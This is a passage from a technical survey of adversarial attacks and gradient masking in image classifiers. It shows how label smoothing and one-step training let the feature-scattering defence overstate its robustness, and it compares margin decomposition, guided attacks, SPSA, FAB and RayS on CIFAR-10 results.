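A more direct test is to run PGD on only one term of the margin loss. On the ordinary network, this weakened the attack, as expected when half of the information is discarded. On the feature-scattering network, however, raising only the highest wrong-class score worked better than using the full margin loss. Lowering only the true class's score gave almost the same result as cross-entropy, so the true-class term seems to dominate both standard losses.

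### The margin decomposition attack

The attack that Ma and colleagues built from this follows one term first and the full loss afterwards. Each run starts at a random point within the limit and takes 100 steps:

1. For the first 20 steps, it either raises the highest wrong-class score or lowers the true class's score, alternating from one restart to the next.
2. For the other 80 steps, it raises the full margin loss.

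At the usual limit of 8, the step size starts at 16 and shrinks to zero in each of the two stages. A multi-targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class score with the score of one chosen class and runs 100 steps for each class. An ensemble combines both versions with FAB and with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, on the released feature-scattering network and on a network that they trained themselves with ordinary adversarial training:

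| Attack | Feature scattering | Ordinary adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 69.35 | 45.32 |
| PGD, margin loss | 69.56 | 51.49 |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 51.82 | 51.22 |
| Diversified start (ODI) | 44.89 | 47.23 |
| Margin decomposition | 42.16 | 44.70 |
| Margin decomposition, multi-targeted | 36.72 | 44.49 |
| Ensemble | 36.25 | 44.45 |

The ensemble's 36.25% is 0.4 points below AutoAttack's result, and also below the figure that RobustBench lists as the lowest known for this network.

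The row for the diversified start is the most informative. This attack, output diversified initialization (ODI), gives every class's score a random weight, spends its first two steps raising the weighted sum, and then attacks the margin loss in the ordinary way. It used the same number of steps, step size and restarts as the PGD attack in the first row, but fooled the network on about 2,450 more images. The network's gradients are evidently good enough for an attack to find these adversarial examples from a suitable starting point.

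Random pixel noise doesn't provide such starting points. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 test images, taking 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points per image, and still measured 64.10% accuracy. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, made the attack slightly weaker than plain 40-step PGD.

They also tried SPSA, a gradient-free attack that one of the NeurIPS reviewers had suggested to Zhang and Wang. It succeeded on 28.2% of images with its usual loss, slightly below PGD, and on 45.6% with the two-stage loss from margin decomposition. SPSA uses only the network's outputs, so the problem must be the loss that the attacks maximize, regardless of how they estimate its gradient.

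Ma and colleagues took SPSA's weak first result as one sign that the network does not have the older kind of masking, in which the gradients themselves are useless. By the same reasoning, Square Attack's result would have suggested that it does, because that attack was more effective than PGD on this network.

### The odd margin-loss result

The second row of the table doesn't fit with other results. Zhang and Wang had measured 60.6% with 100 steps on the margin loss, while Ma and colleagues got 69.56% on the same released network with the same number of steps.

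A difference in step size can't account for the 9-point gap. Ma and colleagues used steps of 0.8 for PGD and ODI but give no step size for the margin-loss attack, while Zhang and Wang's 20-step evaluation code used steps of 2. Croce and Hein's margin-loss results at those two step sizes differed by only 0.7 points.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) also lists 60.6%, for a step size of 2. However, all its PGD and margin-loss scores for this network match Zhang and Wang's to the decimal, so they may not have been measured independently.

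A weak implementation seems more likely. On the ordinary network, the margin-loss attack did 6 points worse than cross-entropy, while Mądry and colleagues had found a difference of only 1 point between the two losses. The details remain unknown, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives a general warning consistent with this explanation, describing robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

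The discrepancy affects how much of the gain can be credited to the decomposition. In the table, margin decomposition improves on the margin loss by 27 points. But Croce and Hein had already reached 48.6% by running plain PGD on the margin loss with steps of 16, the same size as the first step in margin decomposition, which improves on that result by about 6 points. Ma and colleagues also found that larger first steps clearly strengthened their attack, so some of its success comes from the larger steps rather than from separating the terms.

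### What smoothing does to a network's scores

All three defences on which PGD's figure fell furthest under margin decomposition (adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training) use label smoothing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what it does to the training loss. Write M_i for the gap between the true class's score and the score of wrong class i. With K classes and smoothing strength s, the cross-entropy becomes

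$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{s}{K} \sum_{i \ne y} M_i$$

The first term, the ordinary loss, falls as the gaps grow, while the second term rises, so training settles where the two balance. In their networks, scores ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from about −0.3 to 2.2 with a smoothing strength of 0.5.

A narrow range of scores is harmless in itself and even prevents one kind of gradient masking, in which a network becomes so confident that its gradients round to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this problem in networks that read ballots, and a modified ratio loss that got around it.

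What matters more for an attack is that smoothing pushes all the wrong classes towards the same score. The cross-entropy gradient for an image is

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \nabla z_j$$

When a network matches its smoothed target exactly (s = 0.5, ten classes), the gradient gives the true class's score a weight of 0.45 and each wrong class's score a weight of 0.05. An attacker needs only one wrong class to outscore the true class, but this gradient pushes all nine wrong scores up equally. Where raising one lowers another, the pushes cancel, leaving mainly the push to lower the true class's score.

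Ma and colleagues also suspect that training the wrong classes to have equal scores flattens those scores' gradients with respect to the image, which would weaken the wrong-class term of the margin loss too. In addition, if nine wrong classes are nearly tied, the runner-up used in the margin loss is close to arbitrary. This would explain why attacks that target each wrong class in turn did so much better on this network.

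### Smoothing without any adversarial training

The idea that label smoothing makes networks robust already existed when feature scattering appeared. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, recommended it as a defence that leaves training time unchanged, based on tests with FGSM and three other attacks. They thought it made networks less vulnerable by penalising large gaps between scores.

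Fu and colleagues tested this much more rigorously. They trained a WRN-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing strength of 0.9, the value that scored best under PGD, and compared it with a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

| Attack | Smoothing only | Ordinary adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 74.83 | 51.24 |
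| PGD-20, margin loss | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| PGD on each wrong class in turn | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Diversified start (ODI) | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD images made on a normally trained network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

A network trained without adversarial images had 74.83% accuracy under PGD-20, higher than any result Zhang and Wang reported for that attack, even though it had almost no robustness. FGSM did more damage to it than PGD-20, and adversarial images made on another network did far more damage than either. Both are standard warning signs of misleading gradients.

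Unlike networks trained with label smoothing alone, the feature-scattering network was hardly affected by adversarial images made on an undefended network, so training on perturbed images did give it some protection.

Fu and colleagues found that an attack's starting point matters most, followed by its step size and then its choice of loss. They also ran Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which does not need to start near the image, with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the image itself and 8.49% when it started from a black image.

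For this reason they doubt that imbalanced gradients are the full explanation. They think of smoothing as moving the points where two classes' scores cross farther apart, so that fewer are within reach of an attack that works by lowering the true class's score. They say they don't know why smoothing has these effects.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the first stage of margin decomposition as a way of finding a better starting point, so its success would support either explanation.

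### Adding smoothing to normal and adversarial training

Ma and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, training WRN-34-10 networks with and without label smoothing of 0.5 and keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Normal, smoothed | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
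| Ordinary adversarial, smoothed | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD for both networks, by 10.86 and 5.83 points. Under the margin decomposition attack, the normally trained network's accuracy stayed at zero and the adversarially trained network's fell by 0.16 points. The apparent gains therefore came entirely from smoothing making PGD less effective.

Other measurements of label smoothing in multi-step adversarial training show smaller false gains in robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) varied the smoothing strength from 0 to 0.4 on a smaller network and ran 1,000 steps of PGD with ten restarts. Accuracy rose from 52.31% to 52.96% under the cross-entropy loss and fell from 50.55% to 50.44% under the margin loss. Accuracy under SPSA also hardly changed.

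Ma and colleagues think multi-step training limits the damage because its adversarial images push towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the network from giving every wrong class the same score. This would also explain why soft targets are still common in adversarial training. *LTD* (2021) takes its soft labels from a second network and reports no gradient masking. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) smooth the labels of difficult images more than those of easy ones in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), there is still no unified account of why softened labels help.

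### Mask-AT, a defence built to fool PGD

Feature scattering combines smoothing with a one-step training attack, so the question is what those two do together. Naseer and colleagues designed a training method, Mask-AT, to find out. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Add random noise of up to η times the pixel limit to every pixel.
2. Take one FGSM step, using the true label.
3. Clip every pixel back to within the limit.
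4. Train on the result with a smoothed label.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this method, using the same batch size and number of passes as Zhang and Wang, and tested it with PGD-20.

Without smoothing, larger noise raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, which reached 0% at η = 6. This happened because the network trained mostly on random noise. At η = 6 with a limit of 8, the noise ranges from −48 to 48. If the FGSM step is 8, any pixel whose noise exceeds 16 in either direction ends up at the limit on that side regardless of the gradient, and this applies to two thirds of the pixels.

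Then they kept η at 6 and raised only the smoothing. At a strength of 0.75, PGD-20 accuracy went from 0% to about 75%.

When they replaced the single training step with ten PGD steps, most of this effect disappeared. Smoothing seems to mask gradients when the training attack is weak, and much less so when the attack is strong enough to expose the network's weaknesses during training. Zhang and Wang's noise-trained variant fits the same pattern, since it partly withstood PGD without any training attack. Lee, Bae and Yoon study a similar combination, Gaussian noise with smoothed labels, in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*.

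Naseer and colleagues also offer a proof that smoothing weakens the gradients used in training, but it doesn't hold in general, so their experiments are better evidence. The update to the true class's score is proportional to the difference between its probability and its target. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the difference is 0.01 with an unsmoothed target of 1 and 0.49 with a smoothed target of 0.5. Smoothing the target to 0.5 makes the update smaller only when the probability is below 0.75.

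### The guided attack

The guided attack on networks with misleading gradients uses a second network, the surrogate, whose gradients are reliable. At every step, it uses the gradients of both networks. Attacking the surrogate alone and copying the result to the target network would be an ordinary black-box attack, and a weak one.

Write f for the scores of the network under attack, h for the surrogate's scores and S for the cosine similarity of two score vectors. One part of the loss compares the networks' scores on the perturbed image x′:

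$$\ell_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}{e^{S(f(x),\,f(x'))} + e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}$$

Lowering this quantity makes f's scores resemble the surrogate's scores on the same image and differ from f's scores on the clean image x. At the same time, the attack raises a cross-entropy loss. To compute this loss, it multiplies the two networks' scores for each class and divides the results by the norm of f's score vector. The division cancels the narrow scale that smoothing produces, and the product favours images that both networks misclassify.

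The surrogate was a network trained with TRADES, with little weight on the robustness term. Naseer and colleagues tested five training methods, all with label smoothing of at least 0.5. One was AVmixup, from *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (2020). It stretches an adversarial perturbation beyond its normal length, trains on random blends of the clean image and the image with the stretched perturbation, and blends smoothed labels to match. The PGD and margin-loss attacks took 100 steps and the guided attack took 50.

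| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, margin | CIFAR-10, guided | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary adversarial | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 51.3 | 46.3 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 61.5 | 55.9 |
| Feature scattering | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 1.1 | 25.7 | 19.0 |
| AVmixup | 70.4 | 59.7 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 36.0 |
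| Mask-AT | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 | 39.5 | 1.6 | 52.6 | 34.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the guided attack is good but not exceptional. The feature-scattering model's accuracy was 4 points higher under this attack than under AutoAttack. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the model's accuracy under the guided attack was 36.0%.

Feature scattering collapses on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 1.1%, while ordinary adversarial training with the same smoothing kept 23.4%. Auto-PGD with the untargeted ratio loss alone left only 3.0%, so the collapse does not depend on the new attack. Under the guided attack, feature scattering did no better on CIFAR-100 than Mask-AT, which does not use the relations between images.

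The SVHN figures warrant more caution because only the CIFAR-10 network was publicly available, so Naseer and colleagues trained the others with the released code. Their SVHN network reached 25.7% accuracy under PGD-100, less than half of the 52.0% that Zhang and Wang had reported for the same attack. Either their training run produced a weaker network or the two evaluations differed. On their network, adding guidance to FAB lowered accuracy further, to 7.9%.

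### Whether smoothing explains the whole loss

The direct test would be to train a model with feature scattering but no label smoothing, then evaluate it with AutoAttack or an equally strong attack. No such result appears to have been published. Every variant in Zhang and Wang's published ablations kept the smoothing.

The reply to the reviewers included one network trained without label smoothing, which scored 35.3% under PGD. Smoothing raised that score by 33 points, almost exactly the gap between the released network's scores under PGD and AutoAttack. This match is circumstantial evidence that smoothing did little except defeat PGD.

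Removing the smoothing would not have fixed the method's weakness. The unsmoothed network's robust accuracy was at most the same 35.3%, since a stronger attack could only lower that figure, while the smoothed network kept 36% to 37% under several strong attacks. Smoothing may even have added about a percentage point of real robustness.

But smoothing can't be the only cause, because it raised PGD accuracy far less in ordinary adversarial training. Mask-AT suggests that the one-step attack is the other cause. Training with ten feature-scattering attack steps instead of one, while keeping smoothing at 0.5, would show whether the number of steps matters or whether maximizing the transport distance is itself a poor way to find perturbations that fool the network.

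This kind of gradient masking can also occur without label smoothing. Sensible adversarial learning doesn't smooth labels, but it stops perturbing a training image once the loss passes a threshold, for instance when the true class's probability falls to 0.7. Its accuracy was 60.61% under PGD and 39.91% under the margin decomposition attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that any method that steers the network towards a set pattern of scores or probabilities may mask gradients in this way.

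### Hidden masking in TRADES and other recent work

The most striking later case is TRADES, which researchers had long treated as safe. Like feature scattering, its training attack ignores the labels and pushes the network's output on the perturbed image away from its output on the clean one. However, it measures the difference with a divergence between probabilities instead of a transport distance, and it treats each image separately.

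Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. These are two of the runs:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Someone choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would pick the worse one. At these settings, seven of ten runs were unstable, with PGD-10 accuracy at least 8 points higher than Square Attack accuracy. Halving the batch size made all ten runs unstable, while doubling it left none unstable. Giving more weight to the robustness term also made instability rare.

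In the unstable run, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones. This looks like label leaking, although the TRADES attack uses no labels. Li and colleagues think that the network overfits to the training attack, and that gradient attacks can then hardly change its scores. This is further evidence against feature scattering's assumption that leaving out the labels is enough to prevent such problems. The comparison isn't exact, because TRADES also trains the clean and perturbed outputs to match, while feature scattering trains the perturbed images towards their labels.

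They detect the problem during training by measuring the most that the loss could still rise within the pixel limit if its gradient stayed constant. A high value means that PGD has stopped at a poor solution. When the value passes a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the training images, which can return the network to normal. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, lists training diagnostics like this one among five incompatible approaches to evaluation, alongside fixed sets of attacks such as AutoAttack.

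One-step training still produces gaps, though smaller ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a one-step method and tests it on WRN-28-10, the architecture that Zhang and Wang used. At 8/255, the trained model's accuracy was 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

The same mistake has occurred in privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a network's training data by following its gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that recent defences changed those gradients, but researchers kept testing the defences with fixed attacks and settings. Once the attacks were adapted to the defences, the networks leaked substantially more training data than earlier tests had indicated.

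## Attacks with a larger pixel limit or none

Raising or removing the pixel limit is an easy way to check for misleading gradients, because a working attack must reduce accuracy to 0% once the limit is large enough. Mid-grey is at most 128 levels from any pixel value, so an attacker with a limit of 128/255 can turn every test image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, which is wrong for nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the attacker can turn images of the tenth class into something else. If accuracy stays above 0%, the attack has missed adversarial images that exist.

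Accuracy falling to 0% under these attacks has no bearing on safety, because a large enough pixel limit lets an attack turn any image into a plain grey square, which nobody expects a classifier to recognise. It is also weak evidence that the gradients are sound, because the attack may have needed very large pixel changes to succeed.

Researchers still use the test for reassurance. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences based on image compression, argues that if a model consistently fails at large limits, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be real. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) reports attacking one preselected example per run at a very large limit, and all 50 runs passed the check. The feature-scattering network would probably have passed it too.

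### Doubling the limit

Gomes attacked the feature-scattering network and ten other published defences with 25 steps of PGD, at two limits and then with no limit at all. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for four of the networks:

| Training | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
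| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| Fast adversarial training | 55.0 | 31.0 | 49.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| Carmon and colleagues (extra unlabelled images) | 66.5 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 |

Feature scattering passes the test with no pixel limit, but doubling the limit lowered its accuracy by only 6 points under PGD and half a point under FGSM. Excluding adversarial interpolation, the other nine defences each lost between 26 and 34 points under PGD.

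The feature-scattering results are also inconsistent. Any change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than the 39% that AutoAttack left at 8/255. PGD left 61.5% at 16/255, so it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 22.5% of the images. The results for adversarial interpolation have the same inconsistency, but those for the other nine defences don't.

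The scores come in steps of 0.5 points, which implies a sample of only about 200 images per network, so the drop under FGSM amounts to a single image. AutoAttack's 39% could easily be 7 points off in either direction, though it agrees with the 36.64% that Croce and Hein measured on all 10,000 test images. The 0% under the unbounded attack is also uncertain. If 1.5% of all test images withstood that attack, a sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in twenty. On training images, accuracy under unbounded PGD was 0.5%, presumably one image.

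Gomes treats the 4% accuracy left on adversarial interpolation as a sign of gradient masking, but the attack may have been too weak. Its steps were a tenth of the pixel limit, and Gomes doesn't give the step size for the run without a limit. If it was a tenth of 16/255, 25 steps could move a pixel by at most 40 levels, which is too little to turn most images grey.

### Accuracy up to a limit of 20/255

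In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) ran 20-step PGD on Zhang and Wang's released network at four pixel limits, and on Mądry and colleagues' network for comparison.

| Network and loss | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature scattering, cross-entropy | 70.81 | 67.52 | 64.64 | 61.55 |
| Feature scattering, margin | 59.63 | 54.53 | 50.62 | 47.01 |
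| Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy | 45.86 | 28.68 | 19.69 | 14.46 |
| Mądry and colleagues, margin | 47.01 | 30.22 | 20.41 | 14.53 |

They concluded that feature scattering was the most robust of their three defences against PGD, with non-trivial accuracy even at large limits. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 36.64% at 8/255, and accuracy at 20/255 can't be higher. PGD at 20/255 therefore missed at least about 1,000 breakable images with the margin loss and at least about 2,500 with cross-entropy. The unusually flat curve suggests masking more than robustness.

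Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when accuracy doesn't fall as the limit grows. Feature scattering's accuracy does fall, but slowly, so it would pass that check if applied strictly. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a more typical curve for its own defence, with 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255. Comparing how fast accuracy falls with other defences is more informative than checking only whether it falls.

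Hameed and György also ran the elastic-net attack, which has no pixel limit and instead penalises the total size of the change. It broke the feature-scattering network completely, though often by distorting the images badly. It did not reach 100% success on Mądry and colleagues' network, even though that network shows fewer signs of masking. Other attacks in the study did reach 100% on that network, so the elastic-net attack must have been at fault. An unbounded attack can therefore fall short of 100% because the attack is poor, as well as because the network is masked.

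### Why SPSA did not expose the network

To estimate a gradient from the network's outputs, the gradient-free attack SPSA picks a random vector v, with an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and compares the loss at two nearby images:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h}\, v$$

Here h is a small distance. A single estimate is very noisy, so the attack averages many and then takes a step much as PGD would. Gomes used 15 steps with 256 samples per step.

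The feature-scattering network kept 67.0% accuracy under SPSA at 8/255 and 66.0% at 16/255, compared with 67.5% and 61.5% under PGD. A black-box attack that clearly beats PGD is a warning sign of gradient masking, but SPSA did not clearly beat it here. On the nine defences without obvious masking, SPSA was 2.5 to 12.5 points weaker than PGD at 8/255, so the nearly equal scores for this network are slightly suspicious. But the SPSA scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that they come from only about 100 images.

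SPSA is useful when a defence makes gradients impossible to compute. It is less useful here because, as Ma and colleagues found, the problem on this network is the loss, not how an attack estimates its gradient.

### Measuring how much the gradients mislead

Gomes wanted a measure of masking that didn't depend on finding a stronger attack, and proposed several, each averaged over 5,000 images:

- One-step agreement is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from FGSM and from ten-step PGD. If the first gradient is a good guide, the two point in similar directions.
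- Step-to-step agreement is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from consecutive PGD steps. A low value means that the attack keeps having to change course.
- Linearisation error measures how badly the gradient predicts the predicted class's score after a perturbation, as a fraction of the actual score. If the gradient predicts 1.5 and the score turns out to be 0.5, the error is 2.
- Gradient length is the Euclidean length of the loss gradient. A long gradient suggests a loss that changes sharply near the image.
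- Boundary agreement compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary that the attack DeepFool can find.

| Measurement on test images | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Nine other published defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step agreement, 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Step-to-step agreement | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Linearisation error, 8/255 | 2.01 | 2.97 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
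| Gradient length | 0.0207 | 0.0222 | 0.0085 to 0.0115 |
| Boundary agreement | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.51 to 0.90 |

If every pixel ended at the limit, a one-step agreement of 0.48 would mean that FGSM and PGD moved 74% of the pixels in the same direction. For the nine other defences, the figure would be 83% to 89%.

All five measurements separate the two suspect networks from the rest, but not all of them do so on training images. On those images, feature scattering's linearisation error was 0.02, lower than that of any of the nine, and its gradients were also shorter. Yet its accuracy on them was 97.5% under PGD and 64.0% under AutoAttack, so the masking was still present. The first two measurements, the two that Gomes recommends, remained abnormally low at 0.53 and 0.37.

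A low one-step agreement score is suspicious only in a network that appears robust, because normally trained networks score even lower, between 0.06 and 0.29, and PGD breaks them easily. One-step agreement also treats PGD's direction as correct, but PGD misses many adversarial examples on the feature-scattering network, so the measurement could understate the problem there.

This kind of masking doesn't fit the older categories well. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three categories from Athalye and colleagues: gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that depend on randomness, and gradients that are too small or too large to use. Feature scattering's gradients exist and aren't random. Their average length on test images is about twice that of the other defences, but far below the 0.40 and 0.74 of two FGSM-trained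 networks whose accuracy fell to 0% under PGD.

### Carlini and Wagner's original attack

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every limit. If the smallest changes that cause misclassification for four images are 3, 6, 9 and 20, robust accuracy is 75% at a limit of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 16. The contradiction in the PGD results can't occur with this method, because an image misclassified after a change of 6 also counts as misclassified at every larger limit.

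Carlini and Wagner's original attack chooses a wrong class t and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the change. The second falls to zero once t has the highest score. The attack works as follows:

1. Write each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so that the optimizer can vary w freely and never produces an invalid image.
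2. Choose a value for c and run many steps of gradient descent on w.
3. Lower c if the image reached class t and raise it if not, then repeat the search.

The aim is to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The image barely changes if c is too small, but too large a value makes the first steps move it toward class t as fast as possible, with little weight on keeping the change small.

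A different version of Carlini and Wagner's attack limits the largest change to any pixel. It penalises every change above a threshold. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the gradient then affects only one pixel, and the largest change can alternate between two pixels. The threshold starts at 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks by 10% whenever all the changes fall below it, so it takes 33 reductions to reach 8/255.

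They built the attack to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence divides the scores by a constant such as 100 during training but not afterwards. The finished network's scores are therefore about 100 times larger than normal, and the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. The attack succeeded on every image because it uses the scores directly.

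### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed a faster method that needs no constant c. It treats the network as linear around the current image. When the size of a change is its largest pixel change, the distance to the boundary with wrong class i is then

$$d_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\sum_k \left|\partial (z_i - z_y) / \partial x_k\right|}$$

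The numerator is the gap between the scores, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes when every pixel moves one unit in whichever direction closes it. DeepFool moves to the nearest of these boundaries, recalculates the gradients there, and repeats until the prediction changes.

The nearest boundary is not always that of the class with the second-highest score. The image with scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and 1.0 for frog is an example. If moving every pixel by one level closes the gap to dog by 0.02 and the gap to frog by 0.2, the dog boundary is 10 levels away and the frog boundary is 5. With a limit of 8, an attack on the margin loss first moves the image towards the dog boundary, which is out of reach, while DeepFool moves it towards the frog boundary. This difference matters more with label smoothing, because it leaves the wrong classes nearly tied.

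DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, and its later steps do not account for the distance from the original. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

### How FAB stays close to the original image

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, fixed this weakness. Their attack, FAB, begins in the same way but keeps pulling the search back towards the original image:

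1. Find the nearest boundary according to the linear approximation at the current image.
2. Find the closest valid point on that boundary to the current image, and the closest one to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, with a weight of at most 10% on the second, and overshoot by 5% to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the network misclassifies the result, save it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original and continue.
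5. After the last step, search along the line between the original and the best result for a point even closer to the boundary.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels out in the distance formula. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss. PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the scores by a million lowered that to 12.9%, and also using larger steps lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered accuracy to 0.3% with its standard settings and no rescaling.

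FAB probably succeeds against feature scattering because of how it chooses classes and searches for boundaries, since extreme scores aren't the defense's main problem. It chooses classes by distance, or in AutoAttack's version tries nine in turn. It can also cross a boundary outside the pixel limit and then move back inside, while PGD has to stay inside throughout. In AutoAttack, FAB left this network with 38.48% accuracy at 8/255, so the median smallest change it found was below that limit.

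### Minimum-norm attacks in a benchmark

An attack isn't necessarily strong because it searches for the smallest change. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They plotted the model's accuracy at each limit and scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best curve from all the attacks combined, with 100 as a perfect match. Feature scattering wasn't among their nine models, but one of the CIFAR-10 models had misleading gradients.

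Auto-PGD was the best attack on CIFAR-10 when the limit applied to the largest pixel change. It normally works at one fixed limit, so Cinà and colleagues ran it repeatedly to find the smallest limit at which it succeeded. It scored 97.5, or 97.6 when aimed at several classes in turn. The weakest version of Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 62.5, and the weakest version of DeepFool scored 46.8.

An attack's implementation mattered as much as its design. On ImageNet, one version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1 and another 97.0, and Cinà and colleagues observed that the first used cross-entropy loss and the second used the ratio loss. They also treat a success rate below 100% with no pixel limit as a sign of incorrect use of the attack. The weakest version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached only 86.2%.

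### RayS, a distance search that uses only labels

*RayS* (2020) introduced a minimum-norm attack that avoids gradients and scores entirely. It observes only the predicted label, and it moves every pixel by the same distance, either up or down. The task is to find which combination of directions reaches a boundary soonest:

1. Start with every pixel moving up.
2. Reverse the direction of one block of pixels.
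3. Check the label at the shortest successful distance found so far. If the network is still right, discard the reversal, which has cost only one query.
4. If the network is wrong, use a binary search to find a shorter distance that still works.
5. After trying every block, halve the block size and start again.

The attack could make up to 40,000 queries for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy at about 8/255 and the average distance to the nearest boundary the attack found, converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

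| Training | PGD-100 | Margin, 100 steps | RayS | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary adversarial | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 9.7 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 10.2 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.1 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 46.9 | 7.9 |

On the first two networks, the white-box attacks were stronger than RayS, as expected. On the feature-scattering network, RayS beat PGD by 26 points and the margin-loss attack by 10, even though it used only the predicted labels. This is a much clearer sign of misleading gradients than the SPSA result.

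The distances are upper bounds, since RayS may have missed a nearer boundary. The measured distances are about a fifth shorter for feature scattering than for ordinary adversarial training, and AutoAttack ranks the two methods in the same order. The last three networks have almost the same average distance, although their accuracies under PGD range from 60.1% to 75.3%.

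## Attacks limited by what people can see

RayS and the minimum-norm attacks measure distance in pixel values, but people don't compare photographs pixel by pixel. Perceptually constrained attacks replace the pixel limit with one intended to restrict visible or semantic change. At least one such attack has been run on the feature-scattering network, which misclassified every image.

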